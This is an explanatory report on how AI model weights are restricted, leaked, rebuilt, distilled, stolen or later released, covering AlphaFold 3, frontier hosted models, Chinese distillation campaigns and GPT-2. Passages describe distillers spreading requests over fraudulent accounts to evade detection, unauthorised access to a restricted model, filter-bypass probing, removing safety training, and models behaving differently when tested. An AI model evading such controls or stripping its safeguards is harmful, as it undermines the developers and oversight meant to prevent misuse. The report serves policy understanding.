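The company kept its promise on 11 November 2024, when it let anyone download the code for running the model but required people to apply for the weights. "Academics only" is a slight simplification, because non-profit institutes, government bodies and journalists are also eligible under Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form. Applicants give the name and website of their organisation. Google aims to answer within three working days and can refuse anyone at its "sole discretion".

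The weights are free, but no company may use them, and a university researcher may not use them on a company's behalf. Google DeepMind offers no equivalent of AT&T's commercial Unix licence, so a drug company that wants to benefit from the model has to work with Isomorphic.

Under the form, users "must not publish or share AlphaFold 3 model parameters" (the weights), except within their own organisation under the full terms. Some universities are stricter. The University of Hong Kong, for example, tells every researcher to request and use a personal copy. The form allows use only of files "received directly from Google", so someone who finds the weights elsewhere has no permission to use them.

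Users may publish the model's predictions, but the restrictions still apply to them. The terms also ban distillation, since users may not train a similar structure-prediction model on AlphaFold 3's predictions. The server's daily limit had already made distillation slow, since one account making 20 predictions a day would need 137 years to produce a million. The written ban became more important after the weights were released in November 2024, because someone with the weights can make as many predictions as their computers allow.

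Google DeepMind later relaxed the terms for the code but not for the weights. The request form describes the code as licensed for non-commercial use, but by June 2026 the *AlphaFold 3* code repository listed it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A company can therefore use the code commercially but would have to train its own weights.

### No reported leak

Nobody appears to have reported a leak of the official weights. Each file contains an identifier tied to one application for access, and Google keeps records of downloads. Meta could presumably trace its LLaMA links too, but those weights still leaked.

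The better explanation may be that few people needed a leaked copy. Most academics could get the weights by filling in a form, and by November 2024 other people could download a substitute. A drug company that used a leaked copy would also have taken a serious legal risk for a model it could soon replace. Laboratories may still have shared copies privately.

### The rebuilds

| Model | Released | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Licence for the weights |
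|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | September 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial, later Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | November 2024 | 6 | Open |
| Boltz-2 | June 2025 | 13 | Open |
| OpenFold3-preview | October 2025 | 17 | Apache 2.0 |
| Protenix-v1 | By March 2026 | At most 22 | Apache 2.0 |

Chai Discovery, a San Francisco start-up backed by OpenAI and several investment firms, released the first of these on 9 September 2024. Its *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) describes the model as the result of "a few months of intense work". Companies could use it free through a website, even for drug discovery. The preprint, *Chai-1* (2024), states that the downloadable weights were limited to non-commercial use, but the company later dropped that limit.

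The Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance also released models based on AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Like Chai-1, these were closed to commercial users at first, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024). A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then released Boltz-1 under an open licence, in the same month that Google DeepMind began distributing AlphaFold 3's weights. Drug companies could now run a model of this kind on their own computers without asking permission.

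OpenFold, a consortium led by the Columbia University biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, took longer because it set out to publish the training data and code as well as a model, while the others mainly offered a finished model. OpenFold described its goal as a "bitwise reproduction" of AlphaFold 3. Other groups could use the data and code to train variants from scratch, for example on a company's private structures.

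These rebuilds were more strictly independent than Berkeley's Net/2, whose developers had worked with AT&T's source for years. Chai Discovery could not have copied the official weights because Google DeepMind had not yet given them to outsiders.

### How close they came

Chai Discovery reported a success rate of 77 per cent on PoseBusters, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. The test has 428 structures, so the difference is about four structures, and the two models performed roughly equally on this task.

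The evidence for Boltz-1 was less direct. The MIT Jameel Clinic, which announced the model, said that it matched Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3". That does not quite follow, since two models can score equally on one test and differently on another. For example, in the clinic's own figures for proteins from CASP15, a 2022 prediction contest, Boltz-1 scored 65 per cent for the contacts between proteins and small molecules, and Chai-1 scored 40 per cent.

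Unlike AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 can predict how strongly a potential drug will attach to a protein, which chemists otherwise estimate with slow physics simulations. But it was much weaker on antibodies, which are the basis of many expensive medicines. Isomorphic Labs tested its own newer system on 334 difficult antibody structures, and reported 2.3 times as many highly accurate predictions as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. By those figures, AlphaFold 3 made more than eight times as many highly accurate predictions as Boltz-2. That gap is too large to ignore, although Isomorphic was testing a competitor and may have chosen a favourable comparison.

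There is less evidence about the other two. OpenFold released its model as a preview to collect feedback, and scientists who needed an open model at the time were using others. ByteDance's Protenix-v1 outperforms AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks, according to Intelligibberish's *ByteDance's Protenix-v1 Beats AlphaFold3* (2026). Intelligibberish is a small technology site, and Protenix-v1 may do worse than AlphaFold 3 on other benchmarks.

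These results fit Scientific American's judgement in February 2026 that models of this type had "come close to fully matching" AlphaFold 3. Outsiders had roughly caught up within four months at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins. They took longer to get close on the full range of tasks, and at least one model was still far behind on antibodies in early 2026. AlQuraishi explained that improving a model on one kind of molecule can make it worse on another.

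### What made rebuilding possible

The *Nature* paper gave outsiders pseudocode, network diagrams and training settings from which to build their own version. Wankowicz and colleagues had complained that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They were about right, but that delay protected the model only briefly. AT&T had been in a similar position after Ritchie and Thompson published the ideas behind Unix.

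The most important training data were public too. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 mainly on the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists have deposited about 200,000 experimentally determined structures that anyone may use, including commercially. The rebuilds could be trained on the same archive. Google DeepMind had also used tens of millions of predictions from AlphaFold 2, whose weights were already public. OpenFold had to recreate these predictions, but could do so without using AlphaFold 3 or its outputs.

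The computing was expensive for a university but affordable for a group of companies. OpenFold used about $17 million of donated computing, mostly to prepare data. A leading language model costs far more. Drug companies provided much of OpenFold's support because they did not want to depend on Google, and in return they got early access and a say in its priorities. Divided among 37 participants, the computing came to about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI considers cheaper than licensing a model from a supplier like Isomorphic.

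The restriction on commercial use therefore helped to fund a replacement for AlphaFold 3. Some rebuilding would probably have happened anyway, since OpenFold reproduced AlphaFold 2 partly to study and retrain it. It also aimed to give drug companies a model they could use, but that aim lapsed when Google DeepMind opened AlphaFold 2 to commercial users. AlphaFold 3 was still restricted, so the companies had a reason to keep paying for the work.

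In February 2026 Isomorphic announced IsoDDE, a drug-design engine that it says more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the protein and drug combinations least like its training examples. The 27-page technical report gives little idea of how the system works, and the company has no plans to explain. AlQuraishi called IsoDDE a major advance but added that "we know nothing of the details". Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential to the result and expects open models to match it using public data. In November Isomorphic raised $5 billion, partly to develop IsoDDE further (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

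## Frontier models whose weights are not handed out

Google DeepMind gives approved academics the weights of AlphaFold 3. The companies with the strongest general-purpose models in late 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) do not normally give the weights of those models to academics or customers. Users reach the models over a network, and the developer decides who may use which model and for what. Because customers never receive the weights, these models cannot leak in the way that Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu did. But outsiders have copied the models' answers on a large scale, and security reviewers doubt that the developers could stop a determined government from stealing the weights.

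### Public access and vetted users

Anyone in a supported country can use the public models by accepting the developer's terms. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that hosting lets the developer monitor requests, ban users and withdraw a model. These controls sometimes work only after the harm has begun. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, believed to be backed by the Chinese state, using the company's programming tool to attack about 30 organisations. The group had some success, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences*.

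Some customers get a new model before the public does. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and released it to everyone on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing for the research group Epoch AI in *The Epoch Brief*.

Cybersecurity is harder to handle with a single set of rules, because a bank's security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find a way into the bank's payment system, and the model cannot identify the user. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore check the user before they relax the filters.

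OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can join by proving their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a whole security team. In April OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of people, and offered the most thoroughly vetted members GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. OpenAI still forbids members to steal data, spread malware or test a system without its owner's permission. It may also restrict customers whose privacy settings stop it from seeing how they use the model.

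Anthropic was more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it for defensive work such as scanning their own code. Independent researchers could not join just by proving their identity.

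AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. Even the approved users might struggle to handle all the vulnerabilities such a model finds. The Financial Times reported internal concerns that companies would soon find "more vulnerabilities than they could hope to deal with".

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues against limiting such abilities to "a small number of selected organizations". It wants controlled access for a much wider range of defenders, including software providers and local governments. OpenAI had a commercial reason to take this position while a competitor was restricting its model. But a small town may well depend on the same faulty software as a large bank and have fewer people to fix it.

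### Government and on-premises models

Governments can get arrangements that other customers cannot. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the US Department of Defense to develop specialised models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The two sides fell out in early 2026 because Anthropic would not permit some military uses.

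Google also sells a system that runs Gemini on computers in a customer's building, even without an internet connection. The weights leave Google's data centres, but the customer doesn't get a file it may open, modify or copy. Processors with built-in encryption can keep the weights unreadable while the model runs. The arrangement is a little like AT&T's rule tying Unix to a named machine, except that AT&T's licensees could read the source.

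### What researchers can study without the weights

A vetted researcher with hosted access can still learn a lot about a model. They can give it thousands of tasks, measure how often it fails or refuses, and look for wording that gets past its filters. If the developer switches the filters off for the test, the researcher can also measure what the model can do without them.

Government researchers have had more access than ordinary users. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had given AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to their models, classifiers (programs that flag harmful requests or answers) and training data, CyberScoop reported. The researchers used this access to test how well the models resisted attack.

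Hosted access normally lets researchers see a model's answers but not its internal calculations. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test could use the weights to compare the numbers inside the model during tests and ordinary use, then alter some of them to see whether the behaviour changes. AISI says that some of its research on making models transparent requires weights.

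A researcher without the weights also cannot freely test how easily someone could remove the safety training, or repeat an experiment after the developer withdraws the model. The developer can run such experiments on the researcher's behalf, but then the researcher has to trust the company being studied. Lions's students in 1976, by contrast, could check anything he told them about Unix against the source.

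### Distillation by Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies alleged the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

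Distillation uses the same basic method Stanford used for Alpaca. If the stronger model's answers include the steps of a long programming job, the new model can learn to imitate those steps too. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The agencies objected to companies using it to take restricted abilities from other developers' models.

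Their warning listed the models each company had targeted and described how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests over different accounts and platforms. This would make any single account look less suspicious. RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026) judged the accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba the most significant.

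American developers had published some evidence earlier in the year. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is about 300 times the number of examples in Alpaca's training set. Anthropic attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

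Anthropic and OpenAI can see accounts, payments and patterns of requests, so they are well placed to notice distillation. But they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect their records. The government's warning supports their accusations, though the agencies probably relied partly on what the developers told them. It would still be surprising if no such distillation had happened, given how cheap and effective it is.

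It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of the Chinese models. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But billions of tokens are a small part of a large model's training data. Fifteen billion would be about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The agencies may still be right, because a small number of good examples late in training can have a large effect, as they did with Alpaca.

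Chinese officials had already rejected similar accusations in the spring. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation let foreign companies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, and could also strip out their safeguards (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*) and said that China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property (TechRadar, *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*). The embassy's denials were general and did not explain the accounts that Anthropic had described.

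Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that, after the September warning, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Martindale also pointed out that developers will find it hard to stop others from buying customers' conversations with a model. A software company might use Claude legitimately for a year and then sell its records, while appearing to Anthropic to be an ordinary customer.

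### Resold and stolen access

Some people reach hosted models through an intermediary. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, for example, but a reseller can open accounts elsewhere and forward Chinese customers' requests for a fee. WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026), which summarises the September warning for water companies, describes a grey market in these services, which are known as "transfer stations". To the developer, all the traffic appears to come from the reseller.

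In February, Anthropic described one network that resold access through more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so no single account stood out. When Anthropic banned an account, the reseller could replace it.

Restricted models have the same weakness. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed the model's online location from the pattern of earlier names. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems.

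A restriction that limited access to about 50 organisations therefore seems to have failed even faster than Meta's restriction on LLaMA, and in a similar way, through one person with legitimate access. The consequences were much smaller because the forum's members could send requests to the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic, unlike Meta, could shut them out.

### Theft of the weights

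In its 2024 report on protecting weights, RAND defined five levels of security according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
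| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was "even fully" at level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

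Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because an outsider may not know about some of the defences. But Anthropic had already conceded the main point in an August risk report, where it said that its security for its more capable models was not good enough and that it did not count on stopping sophisticated insiders or governments that used previously unknown software flaws. It added that no other leading developer could stop them either.

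Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures would slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies should be required to do much more. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an earlier argument for government help, estimated that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and a massive investment.

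Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that the developers have been hiring people from US intelligence to defend against foreign spies. They can also make the weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that out would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and about three months at one megabit a second. Anthropic has set such a limit, which gives its staff more time to notice a theft. It does less to stop an insider who can change the settings or carry out a disk.

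No theft of a leading hosted model's weights seems to be publicly known, though a government that had stolen them would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know. The nearest cases involved other information. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes one from 2023, in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned private details of its technology.

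### How soon open-weight models reach similar scores

Competitors may not need the weights if they can soon build something as good. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public hosted models in early December 2026. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different periods on one scale. For each open model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score.

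Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days before 3 December. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the date of the comparison. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December only because nobody had released a better open model. It will shrink again when somebody does. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind when they came out, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

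In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. It combined the results of several security tests into one index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, the best result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

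Epoch counted back from October, not from the release of GLM-5.3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed that model on 21 August, when it was already out, so counting from its release would shorten the gap by about two months. AISI counted from release to release and found a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

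AISI's tests also show why the answer is a range. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind.

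Comparing Raschka's three months with Epoch's six or seven does not show that open models are particularly weak at hacking, because Raschka's leading open model did not exist when Epoch made its comparison. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap since January 2026 was four months. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall, with overall abilities resembling those of a model from December 2025 and hacking abilities resembling those of one from February 2026. All these figures exclude models that developers have built but not released, so the gap between open models and the best private ones is probably larger.

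### Why a similar score is not a copy

An index reduces thousands of answers to one number, so two models can have the same score without one being a copy of the other. Two students can likewise each get 70 per cent in an examination by answering different questions correctly. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in CAISI's overall results and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in its security results, but it cannot be a copy of both.

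Models with similar scores can differ greatly in ordinary work. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did fairly well on clearly defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. Developers can train a model for well-known tests, and the tests go out of date. Cloutier and colleagues argue that each test is "a product of a particular era", so it is a mistake to compare models from several years on a single set of tests.

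Safeguards can differ too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help a user develop working attacks on software, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. Stealing an American model's weights would give someone its exact behaviour, including its refusals, which they could then remove. Distilling the same model would give them only an approximation of that behaviour, based on the questions they asked.

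For some purposes, an open model that only approximates the best closed models is enough. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the fix is public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker using GLM-5.3 does not need Anthropic's weights, and Anthropic cannot ban that attacker. AISI therefore regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model able to exploit them.

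## Whether developers later release the weights of older models

Caldera released the early Unix source when Version 6 was more than 26 years old and had little commercial value left. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published the weights of any language model that it first sold as a hosted service, although language models lose value much faster than Unix did. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only a few months, so a developer should lose little by releasing a model from 2020. The clearest examples of older language models being released are GPT-2, which OpenAI never sold, and two models from Elon Musk's company xAI.

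| Model | First outside access | Weights released | Delay (to December 2026 if still closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019, smallest size only | November 2019, full size | 9 months |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | No | 6 years 5 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 3 years 8 months |
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | 4 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | No | 2 years 9 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 2 years 6 months |
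| Grok 2 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Apparently not | 21 months |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues text that a user types. The company had trained four sizes but published only the smallest. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reports that OpenAI withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and produce abusive social media posts automatically.

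The smallest version had 124 million weights, about 8 per cent of the full model's roughly 1.5 billion. OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. OpenAI called this a staged release, though it may not have planned all the stages at the start. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that the company adopted the approach in May, after first withholding the model without a schedule.

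Between stages, OpenAI studied how people were using the smaller versions and gave four research groups access to the larger ones. Some partners received the model under a non-commercial agreement, and others used it through a secure interface. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that developers could instead vet an organisation once and share several models with it, but warned that adding partners makes a leak more likely.

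Nobody seems to have reported a leak of GPT-2, but the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, did leak. Stability AI offered it as a hosted model in 2022 before publishing the weights, which leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### The students' rebuild

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published their own full-size version of GPT-2 by the end of August 2019. OpenAI had described GPT-2 in a paper but not released its training data, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The students collected a similar set from an archive of Reddit posts. They adapted their training program from the code of Grover, a comparable model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

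Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that training their model took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided free. They reported that it predicted unfamiliar text about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the datasets they tested. They argued that many other people could train such a model, and that defenders needed these models because they were the best tools for recognising machine-written text.

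A substitute for the full GPT-2 was therefore public for more than two months while OpenAI still restricted the original. Chai Discovery's model later preceded Google DeepMind's academic release of AlphaFold 3 by a similar period. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it had spoken to more than five groups that had rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish a rebuilt version but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

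The rebuild probably did not cause the November release, because OpenAI had said in August that it expected to publish the full model within a few months unless its partners found a problem or someone misused the 774-million-parameter version. But the rebuild did reduce what OpenAI could achieve by waiting. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI gave a different reason for finishing the process, which was to provide "a test case of a full staged release".

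Training a model of GPT-2's standard cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 by January 2026, according to the programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy could do it in about three hours.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the small difference between the top two scores made the company more willing to publish the full model, since people could already produce almost equally convincing text with the 774-million version.

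Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company did not consider it accurate enough to use alone.

OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse" by November. It had watched public forums where people discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone write the necessary code. This was reassuring about amateurs, but Solaiman and colleagues accepted that their monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals.

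Outside researchers disagreed about whether the delay had been worthwhile. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that it achieved little because the work was easy to repeat, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly said that AI developers would need many historical examples of how to handle risky research, and had to create them where none existed.

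SCO and Caldera had a business to protect, but OpenAI was a research laboratory with nothing to sell when it withheld GPT-2. It therefore lost no income by publishing the weights, which it did once it judged the extra danger to be small.

### GPT-3, GPT-4 and gpt-oss

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with its next model, GPT-3, which it described in May 2020 and began offering as a hosted service that June. It said that income from the service would help pay for research and that hosting would make misuse easier to stop. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model in September 2020, but researchers and other companies had no way to get the weights.

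GPT-3 is a good test of whether developers release the weights of models that have lost their value. Meta's much smaller LLaMA had overtaken it by February 2023, and LLaMA's weights soon leaked. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. By then it was earning nothing from them and anyone could download something better, but it did not publish the weights. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is in a similar position, as many open-weight models are now well ahead of it.

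In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* describes them as new reasoning models, trained on text with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming. The larger model, with about 117 billion weights, worked through problems in steps before answering, whereas GPT-3 only continued the text it was given. OpenAI had therefore not released the weights of an older model, although the release is sometimes taken as a return to its earlier openness.

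For an open release, a new model suits a developer better than an old one because the developer can choose a size that outsiders can afford to run, select the training data with publication in mind and test the model as an open release from the start. It can also leave the methods of its hosted products out of the weights it publishes. Meta, for example, made a new model, Llama 2, available to companies instead of changing the licence on the first LLaMA.

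### The Grok models

xAI was founded by Musk, who had also helped to found OpenAI. It began offering its chatbot Grok to selected users in November 2023 and published the weights of Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI less than three weeks earlier, accusing it of abandoning its original mission, so he had an obvious reason to show that his own company was more open.

xAI released Grok-1's 314 billion weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but did not release the finished chatbot. *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes the file as the raw model from the end of its main training in October 2023, before any fine-tuning for conversation.

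When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Elon Musk said that Grok 2 would soon be open, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*. About six months later, in August, he announced the release of "Grok 2.5", which he called xAI's best model of the previous year. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, uses the older name. The files take up about 500 gigabytes, and running the model takes eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each.

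Grok 2 came with stricter terms than Grok-1. In the November 2025 version of the licence, xAI (2025) allows commercial use only by companies that follow its acceptable use policy, and calls the permission "revocable". Users may not train other general-purpose models with Grok 2 or its output. Under a later clause, however, the agreement places no restrictions on the use of outputs, so a court might have to decide which clause applies. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognise the licence.

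By the time xAI released the weights of Grok 2, it had replaced the model twice and had little income from it to lose. It may also have wanted to compete for programmers' attention. *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* (Jiang) discusses the release alongside gpt-oss and the growing number of open Chinese models. The Grok 2 release is the closest language-model case to Caldera's, although xAI waited one year and kept more control over use.

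Musk promised at the same time that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", as The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (2025) reported. That meant a release in roughly February 2026. Early that month, Musk answered "Yes" when somebody on X asked whether it would still happen. He was only repeating the promise, although TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026) described his answer as fulfilling it. In late 2026, lists of xAI's public models still included only Grok-1 and Grok 2, so the release appears to be about nine months overdue.

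In July 2026 the company, now part of SpaceX, released the source code of its programming tool, Grok Build, after a researcher found that the tool was uploading users' entire codebases. People can inspect and change the program, but the models it uses remain on the company's computers.

### Retired models and the people who want them

Users lose access to a hosted model when the developer retires it, even if the developer keeps a copy. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It cited users who are attached to particular models, researchers who may want to study old ones, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

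Anthropic promised to preserve model weights, but not to give them to anyone. It said it might keep some retired models available, and it still offered Claude 3 Opus to paying subscribers after retiring it in January 2026. Preservation still matters for any later release. Caldera's permission to use Version 4 Unix was of little use until somebody found a tape of it. But Anthropic's promise does not settle what would happen to the weights if the company closed.

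OpenAI faced a public campaign over GPT-4o, whose warm, talkative style many people liked. It removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because many people complained. After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, some users asked it to publish the weights so they could run the model themselves.

A higher-scoring open model could not replace what these users wanted. Similarly, the Unix enthusiasts who petitioned SCO in 1997 wanted the original code even though Linux was free. OpenAI has restored hosted access under pressure but does not seem to have considered releasing the weights.

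### Why developers keep old weights closed

Safety is a developer's most serious reason for withholding an older model's weights, because the developer cannot recall them once published and anyone can train away the refusals. The argument is weak for GPT-3, since people who want to misuse a model can already download much better ones. It is stronger for a recent model with an unusual ability. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, is skilled at hacking, and retiring it would not by itself make its weights safe to publish. Anthropic would first have to compare the model with the open models available at the time, including on dangerous tasks.

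Old weights can also reveal how a company designs its models. OpenAI declined to give even the size of GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report, citing competition as well as safety. Anyone with the weights could immediately learn the model's size and the arrangement of its layers, though not the training data or the training program. SCO had made a similar objection about the old Unix source in 1996. Most of what a competitor could learn from GPT-3 is probably already public. A newer model could reveal more that is useful to competitors if the company still uses the same design. Attackers could also search an old model for weaknesses that its successor shares.

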